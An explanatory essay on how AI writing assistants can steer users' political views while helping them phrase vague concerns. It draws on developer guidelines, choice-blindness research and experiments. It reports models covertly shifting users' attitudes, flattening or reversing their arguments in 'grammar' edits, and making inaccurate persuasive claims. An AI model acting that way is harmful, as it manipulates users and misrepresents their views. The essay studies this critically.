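# Helping users articulate their own views without steering them

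## The task, and the ways an assistant can steer

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are conversational programs that run on large language models and write text on request. People use them for code and recipes, and also to put political and moral concerns into words, whether for a letter to the council, a comment for a public meeting, or just a clearer idea of what is bothering them. Some people start with only a sense that something is wrong and a phrase or two to describe it. An assistant can turn that into a finished statement within seconds, but several quite different statements would usually fit the same few phrases, so the one the person ends up with can depend more on the assistant than on the person.

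Election polling gives a rough idea of scale. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, from late September 2026, shortly before the midterms. Twenty-one percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide who to vote for. The first figure is about one adult in five, although Labow calls this few. The questions covered finding information and choosing a candidate, so they leave out anyone who only wanted help with wording.

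### An example, and some terms

An *inchoate view* is a concern that a person has but cannot yet state clearly. *Articulation* is turning an inchoate view into words the person accepts as their own. If the user doesn't recognise themselves in what the assistant writes, the assistant hasn't articulated their view, however polished the writing is.

Here is an invented message from a user to an assistant:

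> Something about the new apartment block by the school feels wrong. I'm not against housing. It's like nobody asked us.

This could lead to at least four complaints. Each would result in a different letter, and the council would have to do something different to satisfy it.

| The complaint is about | A draft might read | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | "The council approved this block without asking the families who live beside it." | A proper hearing, even if the block then goes ahead unchanged |
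| Child safety | "More cars at the school gate will put our children at risk." | A crossing, or a site entrance on another street |
| Loss of a familiar place | "This corner has looked the same since we were pupils here ourselves." | A smaller building, or possibly nothing |
| Distrust of developers | "The developer got what it wanted and the rest of us heard afterwards." | Disclosure of who agreed to what, and when |

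"Nobody asked us" seems to be an objection to how the decision was made, but people also say it about decisions they would have hated however much they were consulted. "By the school" may refer to a danger or just to the building's location. Each draft also adds something the user never mentioned (cars, a childhood, a developer), and each is plausible enough that a tired person might reply "yes, that's it". A fluent assistant can therefore decide which view the user ends up with by picking one draft. The user may well have had no definite view when they wrote the message.

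*Framing* is the choice of which value, cause or question to present as central to an issue. The four drafts differ in framing. *Stance* is the position a text or person takes on an issue, which researchers often score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The four drafts might all score around 0.3 on the apartment block, so measuring stance alone would not distinguish them. The score also depends on which issue is being scored. This user has taken care not to sound opposed to housing in general, so a draft that drops the sentence "I'm not against housing" changes their stated stance on housing but not on the block.

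*Steering* means moving what a person says or believes in a direction set by the helper rather than by the person's own reasons, whether or not the helper intends it. The definition covers both speech and belief because the two can differ. For example, a resident may sign a letter about traffic while still caring mostly about the consultation. Experiments have also found that people's attitudes sometimes shift toward what they wrote with a slanted assistant.

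Open persuasion is different from steering. If the user asks what the assistant thinks of the block, and the assistant argues that the town needs the homes, the user knows it is making an argument and can answer or ignore it. When the assistant writes a sentence beginning "I believe" in the user's own letter, the user can't tell from the wording that the assistant is arguing for something.

Useful help is harder to separate from steering because it also changes the user's view. An assistant that left every concern unchanged would only be taking dictation. Suppose the assistant asks what the user would have said if somebody *had* asked them, and the user realises that they would have wanted two storeys fewer. The view is now more definite and perhaps somewhat different, but the user supplied the content, and the change followed the user's own reasons.

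The line between helping users articulate a view and steering them is blurry in practice, and the wording of the help does not always show which is happening. The question "Is it the traffic?" is a relief to a parent who has spent a month watching lorries mount the kerb, but a suggestion to someone who had not thought about traffic.

### Where steering enters

There are five points in such a conversation at which the assistant makes a choice that can move the result.

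1. The question asked. "Are you worried about traffic near the school?" makes one answer easy and the others slightly awkward. "What about it feels wrong?" leaves everything open, though a person who could answer it readily might not have needed help. Offering a menu of four possibilities is a compromise, and it tends to hide the fifth.

2. The part of the answer repeated back. Say the user replies that it's the height, and the lorries, and that they only found out from a sign on the fence. If the assistant responds "so you learned about it from a sign", it has kept one of three things. The user will probably carry on from there.

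3. The argument or fact added. A sentence about the local housing shortage pulls one way and a sentence about the accident record of the road pulls the other. Both can be accurate. Leaving a fact out can pull as well, for instance if the council did hold a consultation and the user missed it.

4. The label supplied. "Overdevelopment", "lack of accountability" and "neighbourhood character" are all available names for what the user feels. Each one connects the concern to a ready-made argument and to the people who already make it. Labels for the speaker matter too. The user wrote "us", and the assistant has to decide whether that becomes "parents", "residents" or "taxpayers".

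5. The strength of the final wording. "It's like nobody asked us" could turn into "we would have welcomed more consultation" or into "the council shut us out". The user's "it's like" is a hedge, and it may be there because they don't actually know whether anyone was asked.

These choices build on each other. The assistant asks about traffic, and the user says they suppose the lorries are a bit much. The assistant restates this as a worry about children's safety. It adds that the street is busiest at drop-off time, offers the phrase "a danger to our children", and drafts a letter demanding a halt to construction. The letter leaves out the user's original feeling that nobody had asked them. The assistant never offered an opinion on the apartment block, and a reader who saw any one of its messages alone would find little to object to.

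### Directional bias, flattening and amplification

Across many users, steering can shift stances in different ways. *Directional bias* is an average shift toward one side, whichever side the user is on. *Flattening* moves views on both sides toward the middle. *Amplification* makes views on both sides stronger than the users stated them.

Suppose two residents ask the same assistant for a letter about whether the apartment block should go ahead. A scorer who reads only the residents' own words gives the opponent 0.3 and the supporter 0.7. These scores are invented, as are the ones below for the letters the assistant then drafts.

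| Pattern | Opponent's letter | Supporter's letter | Average shift | Gap between the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional bias | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| Flattening | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Amplification | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |

An assistant with a directional bias might add a line to both letters about how badly the town needs homes. If it instead flattens the writers' views, the opponent's letter "recognises the need for housing while raising some questions about the process", and the supporter's letter includes a new paragraph of sympathy for the neighbours. If it amplifies their views, the opponent sounds outraged and the supporter calls the neighbours selfish.

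Flattening and amplification both produce an average shift of zero, so a test that checks only for a lean to one side will miss both an assistant that weakens the view in every letter and one that makes it more extreme. An assistant can also show directional bias and flattening at once. If the opponent's letter moves from 0.3 to 0.6 while the supporter's stays at 0.7, the average shift is +0.15 and the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. None of these numbers measures a change of framing. An assistant could turn every complaint about the block into a complaint about procedure without changing any score.

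### What developers ask of their models

The two developers that have published the most detailed accounts of how they want their models to behave both address steering. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the assistant to steer the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", directly or indirectly. Under this rule, steering can include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis, omitting viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics. Because refusal is included, an assistant that answered the apartment-block message only by remarking that planning is contentious would not automatically count as neutral. The rule's wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* for December 2025 and August 2026 do not mention the rule on agendas. They deal mostly with teenage users, with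 smaller items such as how to handle false or unsupported premises.

In one of OpenAI's sample requests, a user wants an argument that cities should cap buildings at three storeys. The approved answer makes the case, citing human scale and street life, while the disapproved one refuses because a cap might hinder sustainable growth. That user has already picked a side, so the assistant can supply reasons without deciding anything for them. The apartment-block user has given neither a side nor reasons, and is closer to the user in another sample who isn't sure they like their partner anymore and asks whether to break up. OpenAI approves a reply that leaves the decision with the user and asks what felt different when things began to change. It marks "Honestly? Yes" as a violation. The approved question assumes that something changed, which the user had already implied by saying "anymore".

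OpenAI also wants the assistant to take an objective point of view by default. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override this default, so that hints don't shift the assistant's viewpoint. That is sensible when the assistant answers in its own voice. It suits a draft in the user's voice less well, because a letter that gave the case for the apartment block as much room as the complaint would no longer be the complainant's. The permission to argue any side on request probably solves this once the user has a side. While the user is still working one out, a model that follows the default too literally could flatten the view they are forming.

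Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to protect the user's epistemic autonomy, roughly the user's ability to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. Claude should be wary of promoting its own views and should never try to create a false impression, whether through falsehoods, misleading framing or selective emphasis. On political topics, Askell and colleagues want it to be even-handed, keep unsolicited opinions to itself and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. The preference for neutral terms is directly relevant to the labels an assistant supplies, though a user who calls the apartment block a monstrosity may want the word left in.

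The constitution also has a rough test for manipulation. It is a red flag if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out. Suppose an assistant drops the lorries from the letter because it thinks a complaint about consultation sounds more respectable. If it disclosed that ("I left out the traffic because the consultation point seemed stronger"), the user could treat the change as a suggestion and object, so the test is of some practical use in drafting.

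Askell and colleagues add that Claude talks with so many people that a nudge that would be trivial coming from one friend can have an outsized effect on a society. They name the homogenisation of views as one outcome to avoid. If residents of a thousand towns send Claude much the same vague message about an apartment block and all get the procedural draft, their councils will conclude that people care about procedure.

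But the rule on agendas and the test for manipulation both concern what the model is *trying* to do. A model might choose the procedural framing merely because letters to councils in its training data tend to be about procedure. It would then have no agenda or attempt at influence to disclose, but the user's complaint would still have changed. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem. It describes the Model Spec as a target and says that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The guidance on balance and neutral terms does cover unintended slant, since a reader can check a text for balance and neutral wording without knowing why the model wrote it.

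OpenAI has also set itself a standard that does not depend on intent. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and describes a way to measure such bias. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), the company found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on challenging, emotionally charged ones. OpenAI has since retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT, so the size of the effect may be out of date. The pattern is still relevant because people who cannot yet say what is wrong are often upset about it.

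When bias did appear, it was most often personal opinions, lopsided coverage or language that escalated the user's emotion. The first two can produce directional bias, and escalation is close to amplification. None of the three corresponds to flattening, and a model could soften every draft toward the middle without favouring either side.

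## What counts as the user's own view

The simplest rule against steering would be "do not change the user's view". Applying it means comparing the view the user ended up with to the one they started with. That is easy when the user arrives with a position, but the apartment-block user's starting view may not have been definite enough to compare.

### Whether there is a view to preserve

Survey researchers ran into this problem long before AI assistants existed. Interviewers for an American election study asked the same people the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse found that answers on some issues changed so much that people seemed to be responding almost at random. He later called such opinions *non-attitudes*. People without a real opinion on an issue will often still give an interviewer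 an answer.

Converse used a deliberately crude model in which everybody either has a fixed opinion or guesses. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of people switch sides between two interviews. Only guessers switch, and a guesser has an even chance of choosing the same side twice, so another 20% must have guessed and happened to repeat their answer. Guessers therefore make up 40% of the sample, and the remaining 60% have real opinions. The model fitted best on a question about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

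Christopher Achen, also a political scientist, argued in 1975 that much of the instability in people's answers came from the questions. Someone with a stable but complicated opinion may tick different boxes on different days because no box fits. Similarly, a user whose concern isn't among the options an assistant offers can look undecided when they are not.

John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* offers a third account. People have many *considerations*, meaning reasons or feelings that could tip them one way or the other, and they answer from whichever ones come to mind. Zaller drew on a 1987 pilot study in which interviewers asked people what they were thinking about as they answered, then repeated the interview about a month later. On this account, the apartment-block user might complain about the block just after a lorry has gone past and defend it after lunch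 with a colleague who can't find a flat. Both answers would be sincere. If the assistant opens by asking about traffic, it partly chooses which considerations the user answers from.

Psychologists have found something similar with preferences. In experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, many people chose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot, so which one they "preferred" depended on how the experimenter asked. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) sums up this research as showing that people assemble preferences while answering rather than retrieving them from a stable store. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) favours a milder view, in which people work out their attitudes on the spot to varying degrees.

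The milder version seems right, since some political attitudes last for decades. *Belief systems today* (Kinder, 2006) argues that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much attention as non-attitudes. Zaller later wrote that his model had overlooked attitudes that are harder for politicians to shape and that citizens may not be able to articulate in response to a survey. Such attitudes are close to inchoate views. A vague message can therefore come from a person with no opinion, several competing considerations, or a firm concern they can't put into words, and an assistant usually can't tell which from the message alone.

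### Finding the words can change the concern

Putting a concern into words may change it, even when the concern is firm. The philosopher Charles Taylor argued this in essays of the 1970s and 1980s, including "What Is Human Agency?". He observed that many feelings contain an understanding of the situation. Shame, for example, includes a sense of having done something shameful as well as an unpleasant sensation. If the person comes to understand the situation differently, the feeling changes too. So describing such a feeling can change it, unlike describing a table. A resident who decides that they resent being ignored by the council may start to notice other times it ignored them, and their concern grows to fit that description.

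Taylor thought some descriptions were better than others, because people can deceive themselves or accept a formulation that distorts what matters to them. This means an assistant can get the user's view wrong, which is hard to explain on a purely constructivist account. But Taylor gives an outside observer little help in recognizing a distorted description, since it can also feel clarifying to the person who accepts it.

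The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) gives the strongest reason for a helper to offer words anyway. Fricker describes people who cannot make sense of a wrong done to them because their society has no shared concept for it. One of her cases is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor's repeated sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted name for her reason for leaving, so she put it down as personal, and officials turned her down. Wood and other women then compared experiences, tried out several names, and settled on "sexual harassment".

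A helper who kept strictly to Wood's first words would have produced a neatly written claim citing personal reasons. The new term let her say what had happened. An assistant that offers the apartment-block user the word "overdevelopment" also supplies a concept, and the user may feel the same relief at having one. But the women had already described the incidents before they chose a term, and they rejected several names that did not fit. The user has described nothing about the size or number of buildings, so "overdevelopment" would add a new complaint as well as a word.

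### Choice blindness

A series of experiments suggests that asking users whether the wording fits is less reliable than it seems. The experiments study *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice or answer for a different one.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and gave them a paper survey on a clipboard. Participants rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The first page had a lightly glued slip that stuck to the back of the clipboard when a participant folded the page over. This exposed reworded statements underneath, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted", but left the participant's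 ratings the same. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their ratings, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had intended.

Participants corrected, or later said they had suspected, about half of the reversals. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one of the two, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, according to three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original ratings. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their opinion was strong, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when their original rating was at the very end of the scale.

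The experimenters had also restated each altered position as a question ("so you do agree that…?") to make sure the participant understood it. An assistant does much the same when it checks a paraphrase with the user.

Strandberg and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University marked their agreement with 12 policy statements on a tablet. The software then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved across the midpoint. Half the participants only had to read out their position, while the rest also had to explain it. Everyone could press a button to change an answer. They rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. A second experiment repeated this with 232 people. Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second.

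The table gives the share of later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original answer. Figures before the slash are from the first experiment, and those after it are from the second.

| Original answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% / 67% | 41% / 47% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% / 6% | 10% / 8% |
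| Not altered | 11% / 13% | 12% / 17% |

The unaltered answers barely moved, so these people had fairly stable attitudes on the same kinds of issue. The effect in the first row is somewhat inflated, because participants who accepted an alteration had already been less confident about that answer. Since the software chose at random which answers to alter, it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones. In that comparison, the alteration still moved ratings by about 5 points out of 100 after a week in the first experiment, and about 7 in the second.

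Among people who accepted the false answer, ratings had moved about 20 points after a week if they had explained the answer and about 10 if they had only acknowledged it. (Across all altered answers, including corrected ones, the difference between the two groups was small and could have been chance.) An assistant that misstates a user's concern and then asks why it matters to them may therefore help the mistake persist.

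Strandberg and colleagues don't regard their participants as irrational. People partly infer what they think from what they apparently said, and a mark on their own survey is normally good evidence of their view. A letter that begins "I believe" and has the user's name at the bottom could work the same way, although the user at least knows somebody else drafted it.

### Replications and criticisms

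Other studies have found the same basic result, though at different rates. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports that Democrats and Republicans were equally susceptible. In Wu's experiment, which is closer to using an assistant, fifty people each chose the better of two AI-written replies, and on some trials then had to justify the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the swaps, though they had little reason to care about either text.

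In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues altered the answers of online participants in Argentina, who left 55% of the 4,848 altered answers uncorrected. The altered mark always sat just over the midpoint, so some people may have found it close enough. The researchers then told participants, falsely, that their answers put them nearer the candidate they opposed. Only 5% changed their voting intention, not significantly more than the 3.9% in a control group with unaltered answers. The Swedish election study did find shifts in voting intention. Opinions on single policies are probably easier to change than a choice of candidate in a polarised race. Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they let them stand, so asking "how sure are you?" may reveal a problem that asking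 "is this right?" misses.

The main criticism is that many supposedly blind participants notice the swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs and then explain their choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time but identified 84% afterwards. Those who had kept quiet mostly said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. In a second experiment, 23 people did much worse at identifying swapped faces afterwards. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed about two thirds of the swaps they didn't report.

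They did not test political or moral attitudes, and they accept that their results may not fully apply to studies using sleight of hand. Silent noticing could explain much of the acceptance in those studies. It explains the week-long shifts less well, because a person who privately knew the mark was wrong could have given their real opinion on paper later. Grassi and colleagues suggest that such people changed their minds and then partly forgot their original choice. If so, the false answer still changed their minds. For an assistant, the practical problem is much the same, since a user who replies "yes, that's it" may have missed the change or may have noticed it and not bothered to object.

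People can get better at noticing these swaps. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated an experiment with photographs of faces but interviewed people about some of their choices before showing them the swapped picture. The interviewer helped them recall, step by step, how they had chosen, without suggesting anything about the faces. Detection rose from 33% to 80%. The study had only 30 participants, the interviews took 17 to 45 minutes, and the interviewer knew which pictures were swapped. It still suggests that a user's "yes" is better evidence of their view if they have first gone back over their experience.

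### Four standards and their failures

*Fidelity* is the standard that a statement should match what the user said before the help began. It is attractive because a developer can check the statement against the transcript. But it leaves no room for the user's view to develop. If the apartment-block user realises that they would have wanted two storeys fewer, a letter asking for that fails because it goes beyond their first message. Carmita Wood's claim would also fail once it mentioned harassment. A weaker version, which only forbids contradicting or dropping what the user clearly said, avoids this problem. It would protect "I'm not against housing", but it would also allow all four possible letters about the block, as long as each kept that sentence.

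*Recognition* means the user reads the statement and says it is what they meant. This allows progress and gives the user the final say, which seems right for a letter with their name on it. But choice blindness may make this test unreliable. If people often accept the reverse of an answer they gave minutes ago, they will presumably accept a plausible version of something they never quite said. Users who are unsure of their views are probably most at risk, since participants in both of Strandberg and colleagues' experiments were less likely to correct answers they had felt unsure about. Rewarding a model for recognition alone could train it to write statements people agree to, whether or not they meant them.

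*Later endorsement* requires the user to still accept the statement after time away from the assistant. This filters out some steering. Many of the people who had crossed the midpoint minutes after accepting a false answer were back on their original side within a week. But more than 40% were not, and they would have endorsed the wrong statement both times. Later endorsement can also rule out good help. If the council publishes its consultation records on Thursday, the user may disown Monday's letter even though it said exactly what they thought on Monday.

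*Independence from the helper* requires that the same person would reach much the same statement with a helper of different leanings. Choice blindness does not directly undermine this criterion, because it does not rely on the user noticing anything. The same person cannot repeat the same conversation, but a trial can approximate the comparison by randomly assigning similar people to assistants with different leanings.

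An assistant can easily pass this test without being useful. If it turned every complaint into "the resident has concerns about the development," it would produce the same sentence whatever its politics. Two assistants on opposite sides of the housing debate could also agree with each other while both changing the user's complaint, for example if both made every letter about procedure.

Good help can also fail the independence standard. If Wood had gone to a helper who had never heard of anything like sexual harassment, she would probably have ended up with "personal reasons" again. The two helpers' statements would differ only because one helper knew something the other didn't. The standard therefore makes sense only for comparing helpers who have different leanings but similar knowledge and skill.

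### Using the standards together

The standards are more useful together because they mostly fail in different cases. A slanted draft that the user accepts passes recognition but fails independence, because an assistant with the opposite slant would have produced a different draft. The sentence about having concerns passes independence, but a user who was trying to say something more specific is unlikely to recognise it. Recognition and later endorsement also allow the progress that strict fidelity rules out.

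An assistant that only repeated the user's own phrases would not help them, yet it would be faithful and independent, and the user could hardly deny having said them. To exclude such an assistant, recognition has to mean more than the user agreeing that they said the words. The user should be able to say that the statement expresses what they had been unable to express.

Independence matters most when the user is vague. Fidelity is hard to judge because the first message fits several different complaints, and the user's agreement is least reliable in this case. If a pro-housing assistant and an anti-housing one would lead the same person to write opposite letters, the letters reflect the assistants more than the person. The user's later endorsement is a useful second check, and it is stronger evidence if they have had a chance to talk to somebody else in the meantime.

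When a user states their view clearly, fidelity to that statement should come first. Suppose somebody writes, "I oppose the block because the lorries use the school entrance, and I'd accept it if they moved the site gate". The assistant can compare the draft with this statement and fix the grammar and the order, but it should not turn conditional opposition into a demand to stop construction. If the user changes their mind during the conversation, the draft should follow the new view, provided that the change traces back to something they said or to a reason they had a fair chance to reject.

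Most messages are clear in some places and vague in others, so it makes sense to apply the standards to each part of a message rather than to the user as a whole. A draft should keep a clear statement such as "I'm not against housing," but the assistant should avoid using its own preference to decide what a vague one such as "feels wrong" means. Sometimes the user has no settled view, and two equally careful helpers would write different letters. The letter then can't be independent of the helper, and the best the assistant can do is tell the user that their words could support more than one complaint and let them choose.

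## How writing with AI changes what people say and believe

Since 2023, researchers have run several experiments that come close to testing whether what people say depends on the AI assistant helping them. They randomly give some people a slanted assistant and others an assistant with the opposite slant, or none, then compare what people write and what they say they believe.

### An assistant that took sides

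Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first such experiment on a public issue, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 US adults to write at least five sentences in reply to a post on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and offered to continue their text whenever they paused. They could accept a suggestion word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

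The software added a hidden instruction to each participant's text before sending it to GPT-3. For about half of the assisted writers, the instruction was to give reasons why social media is good for society, and for the rest it was to give reasons why social media is bad. With the instruction only at the top, GPT-3 tended to produce text that agreed with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the full-sentence suggestions supported the intended view.

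A separate group of 500 people rated the posts sentence by sentence. Participants who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

In a survey after the writing task, 45% of participants who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. On a numerical scale, the effects on opinion were small: 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) The views expressed in the posts moved more than twice as far, by about 0.5 standard deviations, so some people presumably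 posted arguments they didn't really believe. In the same way, a resident might sign a letter calling the building site "a danger to our children" without becoming that worried about it.

Few participants noticed the slant. Of those the assistant disagreed with, 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% of those it agreed with. People are therefore less likely to notice when an assistant that shares their views makes their case stronger than they meant.

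Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the writing task, because people asked at the start might have felt bound by their answers. Even these recollections differed somewhat depending on which assistant the person had used, so the answer may be unreliable when an assistant asks a user "is this what you thought when you started?"

The study covered one topic, which the researchers chose partly because most people don't have entrenched views on it. Participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, and took the survey in the same session. Some may have guessed the purpose and answered to please the researchers, although only about 14% mentioned anything like influence on opinions when asked what the study was about.

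### Earlier attitudes, plain lists and warnings

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addressed several of these limits in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both, committing to their plans before collecting the data. Four of them had also worked on the 2023 study, so this is a stronger version of the same test but not an independent replication.

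In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. One of the three main groups wrote without help. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. The third read a list of the model's arguments before starting, then wrote without suggestions. All three groups later gave their opinion of standardised testing in a survey that also asked about unrelated topics, which made the purpose harder to guess.

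People who wrote with the slanted suggestions ended up closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so part of the influence came from getting the arguments while writing, beyond whatever people learned from reading them.

About 30% of the people offered suggestions accepted none, and their attitudes shifted too. An assistant that only offers possibilities and never drafts anything may therefore still influence users through phrases they decide not to use. This result is a little less secure than the others because people chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions. However, Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted none would have started out further from the assistant's position, which makes their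 shift harder to dismiss.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote anything, then randomly assigned each person one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Participants who used it moved from their earlier position toward the assistant's, while people who wrote alone did not, so the act of writing an essay doesn't explain the shift. The effect also wasn't limited to one issue or one side of politics.

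Telling participants that the assistant was biased, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift, although the researchers had expected a warning to help. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Most people who saw slanted suggestions thought they were reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their argument.

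The warnings in this experiment may have failed because a person who learns that the suggestions lean one way still doesn't know which points they would have thought of without them. A general notice that "AI can be biased" is even less informative, so developers probably shouldn't rely on one. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether a warning next to each slanted suggestion would work better.

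### Essays that came out neutral

In these experiments, the researchers decided which way the assistant would lean. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, instead studied models that were not told to take a side. They asked 100 people to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. The other 45 wrote without AI.

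Twelve of the 55 people refused to let the model generate any of their essay, and another 16 used it only lightly, for example to look something up or get comments on a draft. The researchers counted these 28 as light users and the other 27, for whom the model had written at least 40% of the text, as heavy users. They based this share on each person's own report and checked it against the record of the conversation.

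Another model then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 people writing alone had stayed neutral, for example, about 51 in 100 heavy users would have done so.

The comparison behind this apparent flattening isn't fully random, because participants were randomly given access to the model but decided for themselves how much to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness has less to say, so they may be more inclined to let the model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. Someone who feels strongly that money ruined their family is more likely to want to write the essay themselves.

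Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would be fairer, but it would also dilute any real effect. If heavy use raised the share of neutral essays by 68.9% and light use did nothing, access would raise it by only about a third, which a study of 100 people could easily miss. So the 68.9% figure shows that people who used the model heavily turned in more neutral essays, but not how many of those essays were neutral because of the model.

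Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. This supports the stricter reading of the recognition standard, because a user can be content with a statement that doesn't sound like them. A user might give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation only because the letter is finished.

The second part of the study avoids self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the models' revisions with the students'. The instructions to the models ranged from improving the essay generally to correcting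 only the grammar.

The researchers measured changes in meaning using *embeddings*, which represent each text as a list of numbers, with similar texts close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the students' essays. This happened even when the models were told to make minimal edits or fix only the grammar.

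A "grammar" edit can reverse a writer's reasoning. In one example, a student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Anthropic's Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which no longer follows, and dropped the "perhaps". Similarly, if a resident asked an assistant to tidy up "It's like nobody asked us", the edit could remove the hedge "It's like".

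Embeddings also reflect style, so making an essay more formal would shift its embedding even if the argument stayed the same. The models did make the essays more formal, cutting pronoun use by 31 to 56% even when told to make minimal edits. The distance between two versions therefore overstates how much the argument changed. We also can't tell from the examples of reversed conclusions how often reversals happen. The expert comments might have invited content changes that conflicted with the grammar instruction, but the models shifted the essays further without the comments, so the comments can't be the main cause.

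The two parts of the study suggest different kinds of steering. The essays about money became more neutral, whereas edits tended to make the essays about cars more favourable to the technology. The same habits of a model might flatten views on one question and push them in a particular direction on another.

### Persuasion in conversation

Other experiments leave out the writing task and have people discuss an issue with a chatbot, in some cases to measure how persuasive a model can be. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade, or giving it a good strategy in its instructions, increased its persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring the argument to the person. These methods worked mainly by getting models to offer more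 facts and claims, but they also made the claims less accurate.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had models argue for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences more than political video advertisements usually do. The models mostly relied on facts and evidence, but some of their claims were inaccurate.

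These results show what a model can do when someone tells it to persuade. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a model helps people articulate their own views, because someone who asks for help with a letter doesn't expect the model to try to change their mind.

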